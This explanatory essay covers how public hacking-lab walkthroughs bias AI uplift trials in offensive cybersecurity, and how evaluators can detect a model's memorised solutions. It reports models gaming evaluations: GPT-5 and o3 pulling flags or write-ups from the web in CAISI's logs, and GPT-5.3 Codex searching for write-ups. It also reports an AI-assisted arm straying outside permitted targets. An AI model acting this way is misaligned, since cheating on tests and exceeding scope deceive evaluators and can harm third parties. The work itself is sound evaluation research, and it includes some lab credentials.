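# Published solutions to hacking labs and the measurement of AI uplift in cyber trials

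## Public hacking labs, their walkthroughs and AI uplift trials

A human uplift trial in offensive cybersecurity measures how much an AI model helps people break into computer systems. The organisers give some participants a model (the AI arm), withhold it from comparable participants (the control arm), and set both groups the same task. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. Since attacking a real company without permission is a crime, the trial has to use a practice network, and solutions to the best-known ones are published online. A model may have learned those solutions in training, or may find them during the trial. The trial can then measure how much the published solutions help, rather than how much the model would help someone attack a network that nobody has written about.

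*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a standard design. The researchers matched 40 people into 20 pairs with similar experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. They randomly gave one person in each pair the AI. Everyone had eight hours, an attack computer with the standard tools, and a separate, identical copy of the target network, most of which had no direct connection to the outside. The AI arm used Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands itself, with a DeepSeek model behind it. The control arm could not use any language model. The researchers scored each demonstrated weakness from 1 point, for security information with no real impact, to 8, for complete control of a machine. Participants with the AI produced more valid findings on more machines, though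 the best individual score came from someone without it. The AI arm also strayed outside the permitted targets far more often.

Other trials score people by the flags they capture, which are secret strings placed in the target to prove that a step is complete, or by how far they get along an attack chain, the ordered steps from first access to the goal. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's security evaluation of its Llama 3 models, includes a trial with four such steps: scanning the network, finding a possible weakness, getting in, and gaining full administrator rights. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them offensive security experts, spent one hour on one machine with a search engine, then one hour on a different machine with a search engine and Llama 3. The novices completed 39 steps with the model and 32 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone used the model in the second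 hour, after an hour's practice, which makes the design weaker than one with two separate arms. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) used two arms, with 157 participants and three attack chains.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour university contest that researchers hosted with new challenges, which largely removes the worry about published solutions. But the researchers gave the AI assistant to every participant they studied, so they had no control arm and could not measure uplift among people.

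### Game of Active Directory

Many company networks run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users, computers and permissions. An organisation groups its users and machines into domains, and related domains into a forest. Links called trusts let users in one domain reach resources in another. Whoever becomes administrator of a domain controls its accounts. Happe and Cito (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* that this makes these networks frequent targets of ransomware gangs. Penetration testers often start inside such a network, assuming that a determined attacker will eventually get in, and try to gain administrator access.

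Game of Active Directory, or GOAD, is a free lab for practising this, a small network with deliberate weaknesses that people can attack legally. It was created by Cyril Servières, a penetration tester at the security company Orange Cyberdefense who publishes as Mayfly. In Help Net Security's *GOAD*, Mayfly said the project began because his team urgently needed somewhere to test after the discovery of Zerologon, a serious Windows flaw, and also needed to train new colleagues. The full version has five virtual machines, two forests and three domains, according to OWASP's *Game of Active Directory*, an entry in a public directory of deliberately vulnerable software. Smaller versions have two or three machines. The entry also lists almost 8,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users star projects they like to bookmark them.

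GOAD is more a teaching collection than a test. Its official documentation, Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD*, describes the main lab as "too easy" for use as a challenge because it has so many weaknesses, and directs people who want a challenge to a separate lab, NHA. This would be a drawback for a trial even without published solutions, because success on a network with so many ways in is weaker evidence of skill than success on a network with one or two.

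Mayfly277's *Game Of Active Directory v2* announced a lab with names taken from *Game of Thrones*. Its domains are called sevenkingdoms.local, north.sevenkingdoms.local and essos.local, and its servers include winterfell and braavos. Users download and run a build recipe that sets up every machine automatically, so each copy has the same domains, servers, user accounts and passwords unless someone edits the recipe first. Bureau Veritas' *Thomas the hack engine at Max speed on the IPT tracks*, an account of a hacking workshop held on GOAD, also lists sevenkingdoms.local, along with the network address of its central server.

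The launch post ends by pointing readers to the first part of Mayfly's own walkthrough, a published step-by-step solution (hackers also say "write-up"). Many other walkthroughs have followed. One series, titled *GOAD*, credits Mayfly and aims to cover the whole lab. *Attacking Active Directory P1* works through the opening scan and cites the original write-up. As a result, the same names and steps now appear on the web several times, in different authors' words.

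### Commercial platforms and their rules on walkthroughs

The companies Hack The Box and TryHackMe offer access to vulnerable machines over the internet. Users compete for points and rankings. Published walkthroughs would spoil the competition, so both companies control when they may appear.

Hack The Box's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 1 April, bans sharing solutions, flags or hints for active content. Once a machine has retired, meaning it no longer counts towards season points or active rankings, users may publish walkthroughs and videos of it for education and discussion. They may also do so for the beginners' machines and five small practice networks for which the company has released an official write-up. Exam content must stay secret permanently. Content offered only to business customers, whatever its age, may not leave the customer's organisation.

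Anyone choosing a machine for a trial should check its current status on the platform. *Streaming / Writeups / Walkthrough Guidelines* (Gordon), an older help page, allows walkthroughs only for retired machines, not for those that have merely "expired" and stopped earning seasonal points. It is safest to assume that solutions exist for any retired machine. *Hack The Box Write-ups*, one person's collection, covers only retired machines, as the rules require, and still has a whole section on Active Directory, including Forest, Sauna and Cascade.

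Write-ups of active machines also appear online despite the embargo. In a thread on the company's forum, *Live machines' writeups were not published at Internet before*, a user who had returned after three years reported finding many detailed write-ups of machines that were still live. This is one person's report and doesn't show how common such leaks are. Still, a machine's active status is a poor guarantee that its solution is unpublished, unless the trial's organisers have searched for leaks themselves.

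TryHackMe (2026) has a similar rule but a stricter default, under which users must treat anything not marked as retired as active. Certification companies go further, because a leaked solution would devalue the certificate. OffSec sells the OSCP, a well-known qualification in which candidates must break into a test network within a time limit. OffSec's *Academic Policy* (2026) makes every walkthrough of a course or exam machine confidential, both during the exam and afterwards, and forbids candidates to use one leaked by someone else. The penalties include a lifetime ban from the company's courses and exams.

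Hack The Box's terms also now forbid using its content to train, test or benchmark an AI system without an agreement with the company. The ban covers write-ups, retired machines and copies obtained from third parties. TryHackMe and PentesterLab, a smaller training platform, have comparable bans. A trial that gives half its participants a model and scores them on a Hack The Box machine very probably falls under the ban, so the organisers would need permission. However, the bans do nothing about walkthroughs that are already on thousands of personal pages and may already be in a model's training data.

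### Why researchers choose these labs

Researchers use public labs despite these drawbacks largely because they are cheap and easy to set up. GOAD is free, takes up about 115 gigabytes of disk space, and runs on Windows trial licences that last 180 days. Mayfly ran the second version on a single computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. According to the instructions from Ludus, a system for running practice networks, installation takes a few hours and needs hardly any attention.

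A new network costs far more than its hardware. Somebody has to design the weaknesses, check that they connect into a working attack chain, and make sure that no accidental shortcut leads around it. On the public platforms other people have done this work. Hack The Box has a release committee that examines the write-up submitted with each new machine, and TryHackMe, as BigFawn, in *Making your room public*, explains, also requires a write-up before a challenge can go public. Hundreds or thousands of users then attack the machine, and whatever the reviewers missed tends to come out. (It follows that even an active machine has a written solution from the start. It is just in fewer hands.)

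Public use also leaves a record of how hard a task is for people. Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, measures each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the hardest task took 747 times as long as the easiest. Meta's researchers could look up how Hack The Box users had rated the two machines they used, and most of the ratings fell in the three easiest of ten categories. Without such a record, an organiser has to run a pilot to learn whether the target is impossible or trivial for the participants.

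Hacking labs come with flags that can be used for scoring, and a walkthrough can supply a finer scale. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents working without human partners. They accepted a machine into their benchmark only if it had a public write-up. From each write-up they derived a list of checkpoints, so that an agent that failed to finish could still earn partial credit. This is a sensible way to get more information out of a hard test, but requiring write-ups means that every target in the benchmark has a published solution.

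Finally, other people can repeat the work, since anyone can install GOAD and rerun an experiment on the same network. Happe and Cito, who ran AI agents against GOAD, released their program and all their raw logs for this purpose. But this openness also adds to the published solutions, because a log of a successful attack on GOAD is a kind of walkthrough. In an appendix on grading, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* gives the passwords and the decisive steps for both of its target machines.

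### Four ways a published solution can enter a trial

The least visible way for walkthroughs to affect a trial is through the model's training data. AI companies train language models on large collections of web text, which can include the blogs and code repositories where walkthroughs are published. Training-data contamination is the presence of a test's content or solutions in that data. A contaminated model may suggest the right next step, or even the right password, when nothing on the participant's screen has pointed to it. Cutting the internet connection during the trial does not help, because the solution is already in the model. The organisers usually cannot inspect the training data.

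Web search during the test is easier to see and control. It is one form of solution contamination, in which the participant or the model finds the solution while the test is under way. In Meta's trial, participants could search the web in both hours, but the organisers withheld the names of the two machines. That prevents the most obvious search, but a target has other details that can be searched for, such as an unusual file name or a combination of software versions. The Hack The Box user who complained about leaks came across the write-ups by looking up the technologies that a target's web page used. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave their agents a search tool and filtered known write-ups and direct references to the flags out of the results, though the filter can't remove write-ups that it doesn't detect.

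An earlier user may also have left a solution in the environment itself, such as a command history, a cracked password in a temporary file, or an account that a previous attacker created. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, saw one AI model save time by building on what another had left on the target. The routine remedy is to reset the machines. Meta's organisers wiped the attack computers' home directories and shut down the target machines between sessions, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues restored both attacker and target to a clean state before each run.

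Participants may also remember a lab's solution themselves. People who know enough to take part in a hacking study have often trained on these labs. Mayfly told Help Net Security that teachers in Australia and Brazil use GOAD in their classes, and that colleagues use it to prepare for certificates. Meta sorted volunteers into its expert group partly by whether they had played this kind of challenge before or held a certificate such as the OSCP, so its experts were the participants most likely to have already seen a Hack The Box machine. Someone who solved the target two years ago may remember only that the way in was through the printer, but that would help a great deal in a one-hour trial. No technical measure removes this knowledge, but organisers can ask participants about it beforehand or choose a target that none of them can have seen.

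### Walkthroughs as training material

Walkthroughs can enter training data by accident, but some researchers add them deliberately, because a good write-up records how a person reasoned from one observation to the next, and such records are scarce. He and colleagues list Cipher as an early example. This small model, trained on 300 Hack The Box write-ups, matched a Llama model ten times its size.

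Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, worked on a larger scale. They gathered write-ups from CTFtime, a website that tracks hacking contests, and discarded the short and uninformative ones, leaving 6,188 that covered 4,610 challenges. Write-ups alone are poor training material for an agent because they rarely include the failed attempts or the exact output of each command. So the researchers had two copies of a language model act out each challenge. One played the contestant and was given only the task. The other played the computer and was given the write-up and the flag. It generated plausible output and gave a small hint when the contestant got stuck. The researchers then trained other models on the successful transcripts. The largest of the main models they trained, with 32 billion parameters, improved from solving 20.3 per cent of tasks to 33.4 per cent, averaged over three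 benchmarks.

Zhuo and colleagues excluded all write-ups of the contests behind the benchmarks from the added training data, and they conclude that their models learned general patterns of reasoning. This seems broadly right, though some of the gain may come from learning to operate the test software. That seems to be at least part of the reason one small coding model rose from 0 to 46.2 per cent on the easiest benchmark. Training on thousands of solutions still made models better at problems whose solutions were not among them. A walkthrough in the training data is therefore not always a defect in a trial, because some of what a model learns from it is real skill that would also help a real attacker.

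### Instance knowledge and technique knowledge

Two terms distinguish these effects. Technique knowledge is knowledge of an attack method that works on any network with the same weakness. Instance knowledge is knowledge of one lab, such as its user names, passwords and order of steps.

Mayfly277's launch post for GOAD, for example, lists about thirty techniques, including "Password in description". Active Directory has a free-text description field for each user account, and a careless administrator may note the account's password there, where other users can read it. Knowing to check this field because administrators make this mistake is technique knowledge, and it is useful in any company where someone has made it. Instance knowledge is knowing which of GOAD's users has a password in that field and what the password is, which is useless on any other network.

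The order of steps belongs with instance knowledge, along with names and passwords, though the distinction is less clear than the example suggests. Suppose that a model retains neither the user nor the password, but does retain from several walkthroughs that the description fields are a good place to begin on a network called sevenkingdoms.local. Every method it proposes is general, but it tries this one before the thirty others because of the walkthroughs. In a timed trial, choosing well among possible next steps can take most of the effort.

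A model has technique knowledge if what it learned still works once the names, passwords and path have changed, regardless of where it learned it. A model that learned about description fields from a GOAD walkthrough meets this standard if it can apply the idea in an unfamiliar network, just as a student who learned the trick on GOAD would. An unaltered copy of GOAD does not test this, because a participant whose model recalls the answer captures the same flag as one whose model worked it out.

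## How contamination changes the measured uplift

Comparing the public lab with a hypothetical second lab shows how much published solutions distort a trial. The second lab has the same kinds of weaknesses and is just as hard for someone who has seen neither, but nobody has published a solution to it. If 20 per cent of the control arm and 35 per cent of the AI arm reach the goal on the second lab in the time allowed, the uplift the organisers want to measure is 15 percentage points.

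On the public lab, the solutions change the success rate in both arms. Let m be the number of points they add in the AI arm, and w the number they add in the control arm. Then

measured uplift = (35 + m) − (20 + w) = 15 + (m − w)

and, for any starting figures,

measured uplift = uplift on an equivalent unpublished lab + (m − w)

This follows from the definitions of m and w alone, so it holds however the solutions got into the trial. The bias depends on the difference in how much the solutions help each arm, not on how many walkthroughs exist. One obscure write-up makes the measured uplift wrong if it helps only one arm, while a hundred walkthroughs leave it correct if they help both arms equally.

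The table applies the formula to three invented trials that all start from the same 15 points.

| Trial | Control arm | AI arm | w | m | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished lab | 20% | 35% | – | – | 15 points |
| Public lab, no walkthroughs allowed, but the model remembers one | 20% | 55% | 0 | 20 | 35 points |
| Public lab, both arms may search the web | 60% | 65% | 40 | 30 | 5 points |
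| Public lab, nearly everyone succeeds | 95% | 95% | 75 | 60 | 0 points |

If the organisers forbid walkthroughs and enforce the ban, the control arm's success rate stays at 20 per cent. But the model can still reproduce steps from its training data, which raises the AI arm's success rate by 20 percentage points and more than doubles the measured uplift.

When both arms may search the web, half of the control participants who would have failed find a walkthrough and follow it to the end, which raises the control arm's success rate from 20 to 60 per cent. The AI arm improves less, because only 65 per cent of its participants would have failed without a walkthrough, compared with 80 per cent of the control arm. The measured uplift falls from 15 points to 5, although the model would be as useful as before against a network without a walkthrough.

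If walkthroughs turn the same fraction r of would-be failures into successes in each arm, the measured uplift is (1 − r) times the true uplift. When r is one half, a true uplift of 15 points shows up as 7.5. The table has 5 instead because some people with a model will ask it rather than search, and so miss the walkthrough. When the walkthroughs are clear and the time limit is generous, r approaches 1 and the measured uplift disappears, as in the last row. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. It is probably the worst of the three results for a safety decision, because a reader would conclude that the model doesn't help hackers.

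Contamination distorts uplift reported as a ratio, not just as a difference. The AI arm succeeds 1.75 times as often as the control arm on the unpublished lab, but 2.75, 1.08 and 1 times as often in the three contaminated trials.

How large each kind of error can be depends on how hard the lab is and how good the model is. Since no success rate can exceed 100 per cent, m can't be larger than the AI arm's failure rate on the unpublished lab. Inflation can therefore be largest on very hard targets, such as the two harder attack chains in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which almost nobody completed with or without AI. On a public lab of that difficulty, a model that remembered the solution could produce a large measured uplift even if the true uplift were close to zero.

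With stronger models, contamination more often hides uplift than inflates it. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the challenges from that trial to AI agents available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, and the whole set cost less than $20. Suppose that 95 per cent of people with such an agent succeed on an unpublished lab, against 20 per cent without it. The uplift is 75 percentage points, and if the lab had been published, the agent's recall of the solution could add at most 5. But if the control arm may read walkthroughs and reaches 60 per cent, the measured uplift cannot be more than 40. So on labs that are easy for current agents, the organisers' main concern should be what the control arm can look up.

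### Web rules for the control arm

The first two contaminated trials in the table could use the same lab and model, yet one measures an uplift of 35 points and the other 5, because the organisers set different rules about using the web. Readers therefore need to know what the control arm was allowed to read before they can interpret an uplift figure from a public lab.

There is no standard rule for what the control arm of an uplift study may use. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in cybersecurity and other fields. Some studies limited the control arm to basic internet search or tools without AI, while others provided human experts or alternative software. The interviewees stressed that uplift is always relative to the control condition, and that failing to state that condition misleads readers.

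Trials commonly give the control arm everything that is already public. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counts only the gain over what people can achieve with other public sources, so control participants have an ordinary search engine. This is sensible, since a terrorist without the model would have one too.

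But the rule causes a problem with a public hacking lab that it does not cause with chemistry. Published chemistry describes the same substances that a real attacker would use, so a control participant who finds a helpful paper has found something the attacker could also find. A GOAD walkthrough describes how to break into that particular lab, so someone who reads it during the trial has an advantage that no attacker has against a real company.

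Leaving the web open and blocking only the walkthroughs is a better compromise, but it is hard to do well. Since any filter misses some walkthroughs, organisers may block hacking blogs entirely, which also removes explanations of general techniques that a real attacker could read. The control arm may then do worse than it would have on the unpublished lab with the whole web available. If it falls from 20 to 14 per cent, w is −6, and the measured uplift grows by 6 points even if the model has memorised no solutions.

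Cutting off the internet altogether is easier to enforce, but it makes this last problem worse. The model becomes the only reference available, so part of the measured uplift comes from having any reference at all.

The same rule should apply to both arms and to any search tool built into the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations drawn from medicine, psychology and other fields, recommends matching access to information across the arms. If the AI arm has more access to the web, the trial measures the combined effect of the model and the web. Even the same rule can affect the arms differently. In the first contaminated trial, nobody in either arm could open a walkthrough, but the AI arm still benefited from one through the model.

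Organisers also have to keep AI out of the control arm. One interviewee expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. Participants may also break the rule by accident, since some search engines put an AI-written answer above the results. Methodologists call AI use in the control arm "contamination" too, although it doesn't involve published solutions. It raises the control arm's success rate and so shrinks the measured uplift.

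The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocking sites on the network, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study for participants who admit to cheating. All of these would also work against forbidden walkthroughs. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers can then exclude the data of those who confess. But the people who cheat may be those who were struggling most, in which case removing them would make the control arm look better than it was. It seems safer to follow the 33 guidelines, which recommend counting everyone in the arm to which they were assigned and using the corrected analysis only as a check.

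On balance, it is best to give both arms open web access and choose a target whose solution is not online. Control participants can then look up any technique they like, as an attacker would, and there is no walkthrough to block. If the organisers have to use a public lab, they should block the walkthroughs they know of in both arms, leave the rest of the web open, and record what people search for.

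### What counts as inflation

The formula treats m as an error, but one might object that models can learn real skill from walkthroughs.

The objection is correct for technique knowledge. Company networks share many of the weaknesses that GOAD teaches, which is why penetration testers train on it. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a review of 19 papers on AI-driven attacks, cites research showing that people apply what they learn in capture-the-flag exercises to real penetration tests. It also warns that such exercises may not fully represent real tests, so the transfer is probably incomplete. It would be odd to count this learning as real in people but not in models.

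The formula gives the model credit for technique knowledge, because that knowledge also helps on the unpublished lab and so is part of the 35 per cent. Only the help that disappears on the unpublished lab belongs in m.

A remembered GOAD password is a clear example of contamination. Real attackers do sometimes know things about a particular victim, though, because passwords from earlier breaches circulate among criminals. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* imitated this in a separate test of AI agents without human partners, giving the model five leaked pairs of user names and passwords, one of which worked. Such leaks are a good reason to include a leaked password in the scenario and give it to both arms. They do not justify counting a memorised walkthrough as uplift, because it may supply every password and the order in which to use them, and only one arm receives it.

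The order of steps is harder to classify because, in a chat log, an order that works only in the lab can look like sensible general advice. A tester attacking an Active Directory network will often list the users, get into one weakly protected account, use it to look for a more powerful one, and repeat this until they find an administrator's account. A model that learned this sequence from GOAD would do well against many real companies, for the same reason an experienced tester would. But going straight to one server and ignoring the rest, because the walkthrough did, may work only in the lab.

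Whether a remembered order of attack steps counts as inflation depends on what "equivalent" means in the formula. If the comparison lab is a renamed copy of the public one, the attack chains are the same, so the remembered order still works and the help it gives counts as real uplift. If the designers keep the types of weakness but arrange them differently, an order specific to the public lab stops working, and the help it gave there counts as inflation, m.

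The second standard is stricter and usually better, because real networks differ in their arrangement. But it can be too strict if designers avoid every familiar arrangement just to keep the model from relying on memorised material, because their labs then also penalise knowledge of what real networks look like. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried that its labs might not be realistic enough and said that if they weren't, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

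Suppose that, of the 20 extra points in the first contaminated trial, 8 come from remembered names and passwords and 12 from the remembered order. A copy of the lab with new names and passwords would then show an uplift of 27 points, and one that also changed the order would show 15. If the remembered order works on half of the networks that attackers meet, the fairest figure is about 21. Nobody has a good estimate of that proportion, so reporting the range from 15 to 27 would be more honest than choosing a number within it.

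### Prior practice

A participant who has solved the lab before also brings instance knowledge to the trial. Random assignment does not remove the resulting bias, even though it puts equal numbers of these people in each arm on average. If 30 per cent of each arm have solved the lab and can do so again, the success rate rises from 20 to 44 per cent in the control arm and from 35 to 54.5 per cent in the AI arm. The control arm gains more because more of its participants would otherwise have failed. The measured uplift therefore falls from 15 percentage points to 10.5.

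In a small trial, chance can also put more people who already know the lab in one arm than the other. Three extra in a control arm of 20 would raise its success rate by about 12 points, nearly enough to cancel the true uplift. Organisers should ask about prior practice before they assign anyone, then exclude these people or divide them equally between the arms.

People also practise during the trial, as they did in Meta's, where the hour with the model always came second. The researchers randomised which of the two machines came first, so a difference in difficulty between the machines should not have affected the result, but this did not control for practice. They acknowledge that participants may have carried techniques over from the first hour, which could have improved their results with the model. Time pressure may have worsened those results, since some participants may have had meetings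 to get to by the end. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer steps with the model than without it.

Gupta and colleagues have one group write an attack plan without the model on the first day and improve it with the model on the second. No group gets a second day without the model, so the improvement includes whatever another day of work would have achieved. They separately report a comparison between people who had the model from the start and people who did not. On a hacking lab, only that comparison would avoid this problem. A participant who returned to the same lab after a day's work might already know half the passwords, and all the progress that followed would count as uplift from the model.

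### Scores based on time

Many trials also record how long people take. The same formula applies, with minutes saved in place of percentage points. The measured time saving is inflated when only the model has memorized the solution and reduced when everyone can read a walkthrough. Completion times can still differ between the arms when nearly everyone succeeds, so they are a useful second measure on an easy lab. But if everyone copies the same commands from the same page, the times will also converge.

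The larger difficulty is that participants who do not finish a challenge have no finishing time. Aguirre and colleagues report that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without, and more technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures cover only the participants who finished, and access to AI changes which participants those are.

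Contamination can bias the result either way. In the first contaminated trial, 55 of every 100 people finish with AI. If 35 of them work the problem out in an average of five hours, the same as finishers in the control arm, and the other 20 follow a solution the model memorized and take half an hour, the average with AI is about 3.4 hours. The AI arm then appears to be about one and a half times as fast, although the model has not sped up anyone who worked the problem out.

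Suppose that in the unpublished lab, the model cuts the time of the 20 people who would have finished anyway from five hours to four, and helps 15 weaker participants finish in seven. All 35 have benefited, but the average finishing time is 5.3 hours with AI and five without it, so the model seems to slow people down.

Survival analysis, a method from medical research, avoids this error by keeping the people who never finish in the calculation. It estimates the proportion who have not yet completed the step at each moment. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* used this method. Among novices who reached the same steps in both one-hour sessions, each step took on average 9 minutes and 12 seconds less with the model. But when the analysis included everyone, a difference at least as large as the one found would arise by chance about a third of the time. Survival analysis does not correct for contamination, however,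 because it still counts a step solved with a remembered password as a fast completion.

### Why a trial alone rarely reveals the bias

The two success rates from a trial on a public lab are not enough to work out m and w. Recruiting more people makes the estimate of uplift more precise but does not remove the error caused by contamination.

The direct remedy is to run the trial on both a public and a private lab and compare the two uplifts. Unfortunately this takes far more people than an ordinary trial, which is imprecise enough already. Take 78 people in each arm, roughly the size of Aguirre and colleagues' trial, and success rates near 30 per cent. The standard error of the uplift, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

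√(0.3 × 0.7 / 78 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 78) = 0.073

The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 14 points either way. A measured uplift of 15 points would therefore be compatible with a true uplift of about 1 to 29 points.

Comparing two uplifts involves four groups, with and without AI on each lab, and the chance variation of all four adds up. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(4 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n), or √(0.84 / n). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80 per cent). For a difference of 10 points this gives

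n = 2.8² × 0.84 / 0.10² ≈ 660

That is 660 people in each of four groups, or 2,640 in all. Detecting a 10-point uplift on a single lab takes a quarter as many, with 330 in each of two arms. This matches the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that testing a difference between effects takes about four times as many people as testing one effect. The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new claims about AI, which would raise the requirement to about 1,120 people per group.

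A larger bias is easier to detect but still requires a large trial. Detecting the 20-point inflation in the first contaminated trial would take about 156 people in each of the four groups, or 624 in total, around four times as many as in the largest of the cyber trials described so far. A small comparison that finds no significant difference does not rule out a bias. With 78 people per group, it would detect a real 10-point difference only about 16 per cent of the time.

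If each person attempted both labs, and the correlation between a person's results on the two were 0.5, the trial would need about 660 people instead of 2,640. The organisers would have to vary which lab comes first, because practice on the first could improve results on the second. The labs would also have to be equally hard. If the private lab were harder, the uplift might differ for that reason alone.

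Small trials can still be useful. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, with 20 people in each arm, 65 per cent of those with AI reached the internal part of the network, against 15 per cent of those without it. The margin of error on this 50-point difference is about 26 points, ignoring the matching of participants, which may have made the comparison more precise. If contamination had inflated the difference by 20 points, it would account for two fifths of the measured effect rather than all of it, but no one could detect this from the success rates alone.

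*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) puts more weight on learning how different people work with AI than on a single precise figure, though it accepts that a larger study is more likely to capture the important interactions. This approach suits the problem of contamination well. If a model supplies the correct password in a chat log before the participant has found any trace of it, that log is better evidence of memorisation than the success rates of several hundred people.

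## Testing whether a model already knows the lab

Trial organisers can test the model on its own beforehand to find out whether it has memorised the lab, rather than waiting for participants' chat logs. This costs much less than a trial. The five tests described here range from one that takes an afternoon and needs no lab to one that takes several hundred runs. A clear positive from any of them is a good reason not to use the lab unaltered. A negative is weaker evidence, because each test detects only some kinds of memorisation.

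The team should test the exact model version that the AI arm will use, with the same instructions and tools, because one version may have memorized a lab that another has not. Web search should be off, because otherwise the team could mistake a solution the model looked up for one it had memorized. If the AI arm will have web access, the team should add a few runs with search on to see whether the model looks for walkthroughs.

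### Asking the model about the lab

The team asks the model for facts that appear only in the walkthroughs, using a fresh conversation with no tools and no connection to the lab. For GOAD, these might be a particular user's password, the server that holds a particular file, or the step that follows the first cracked password. Some questions should also reproduce what the model will see in the trial, because a model that recalls nothing when given the lab's name may still recognise the output of a scan. The team can paste in the output of an opening scan, with the lab's name removed, and ask what to attack next and why.

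A positive result is an exact match on something the model could not have guessed. This is hard to find in GOAD because so much of it comes from *Game of Thrones*. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) started each attack on GOAD from the account samwell.tarly, whose password is Heartsbane. Heartsbane is the Tarly family's sword in the novels, so a model could guess this password without having seen a walkthrough.

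The team therefore needs to know how often guessing succeeds. It can estimate this by putting the same questions to an older model whose training ended before the lab existed. If the older model gets about 1 password in 100 right and the team asks the trial's model for 20 passwords, guessing alone would produce at least one match about 18 per cent of the time, but two or more less than 2 per cent of the time. Two matches would then be good evidence that the model had memorised the passwords, and one would be a reason to ask more questions.

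This test misses a good deal of what a model has memorized. Models trained to be cautious may refuse to discuss passwords, and a refusal doesn't show whether they have memorized them. A model may also fail to recite a fact that it would use at the right moment in an attack. The test can also overstate the problem, since a model that can recite three user names may gain nothing from them. The questions take little effort, so a team should still ask each one several times, but it should not accept a lab just because the model failed to answer.

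### Reading transcripts for unexplained steps

For the next test, the team lets the model attack a working copy of the lab alone ten or twenty times and keeps a full log of the commands, their output and any reasoning the model writes down. The team then looks for steps that nothing earlier in the log explains. A script can do much of this work. For every user name, password, file path and flag that the model uses, the script finds where the string first appeared in the instructions or a command's output. The clearest sign that the model already knows the lab is a password that it enters before the password has appeared in either place. Some passwords are easy to guess, though. Happe and Cito give "winter2022" as an example of one that a model might generate by itself, so the team should disregard any password near the top of a standard list of common ones.

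Sometimes the script is unnecessary because the model writes that it recognises the target. In March 2026 a blogger called theartificialq was comparing models on retired Hack The Box machines, using Strix, a tool that lets a model carry out a penetration test by itself. After its first scan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the machine as one it had seen in training and wrote a plan from the attack path it remembered instead of looking for a way in. The blogger, who had thought the results made sense until seeing this, discarded them and switched to machines and challenges published after the models' release. Then GPT-5.3 Codex spent an hour without finding anything and started searching the web for write-ups.

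The blogger concluded that measuring a model's true performance requires building your own targets. The account gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how often models do either of these things. Still, one clear case shows that a 2026 model can recall a usable solution to a retired machine and act on it.

In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched transcripts on a larger scale, using a language model to look for cheating in the logs of its past evaluations. People then checked the successful cases it found. On the 40 contest tasks of Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task using a flag or walkthrough from the web, and one in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same. It found none for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. In one log, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched the text for "HTB",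 which matched the format of the flag, and submitted the result.

CAISI calls this "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from training-data contamination. It notes that a model can look up a solution even when the benchmark is newer than the model, as GPT-5.3 Codex tried to do. CAISI's counts are small, but the true numbers may be higher. Its search may have missed cases, and it had run some models more often than others.

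The same logs contain some evidence that the models had not memorised the flags. Every model CAISI checked for guessing tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts. They usually combined words or clues from the task description. None of the guesses was right, and a model that had memorised the flags would presumably have got at least a few right.

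Happe and Cito made a similar search on GOAD in 2025. They expected a model with GOAD in its training data to take shortcuts, such as using one of the lab's well-known passwords to skip the first stage of the attack. They found no such steps in their logs of attacks that OpenAI's o1 had planned and GPT-4o had carried out by choosing and running the commands. In one run, the two models obtained data encrypted with the password of a user called missandei but couldn't crack it because it was in the wrong format. They then fetched the data again in a format that the cracking program accepted and cracked the password, which would have been unnecessary if they had memorized it.

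This search could have missed some recall. The researchers had supplied a list of likely user names, so a remembered user name would not have stood out. They took the idea from GOAD's own walkthrough, which builds its list from an online film and television database. They had also told the models not to guess passwords against live accounts, which may have discouraged the models from trying a password they remembered.

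A more serious weakness of the test is that a model can follow a remembered route without using any fact before discovering it in the lab. Suppose the model scans the network, lists the users, cracks one password and then searches a shared folder. The earlier output gives a good reason for each step, so the log shows no sign of prior knowledge. But there may have been equally good reasons for a dozen other steps, and the model may have chosen this one because it was in the walkthrough.

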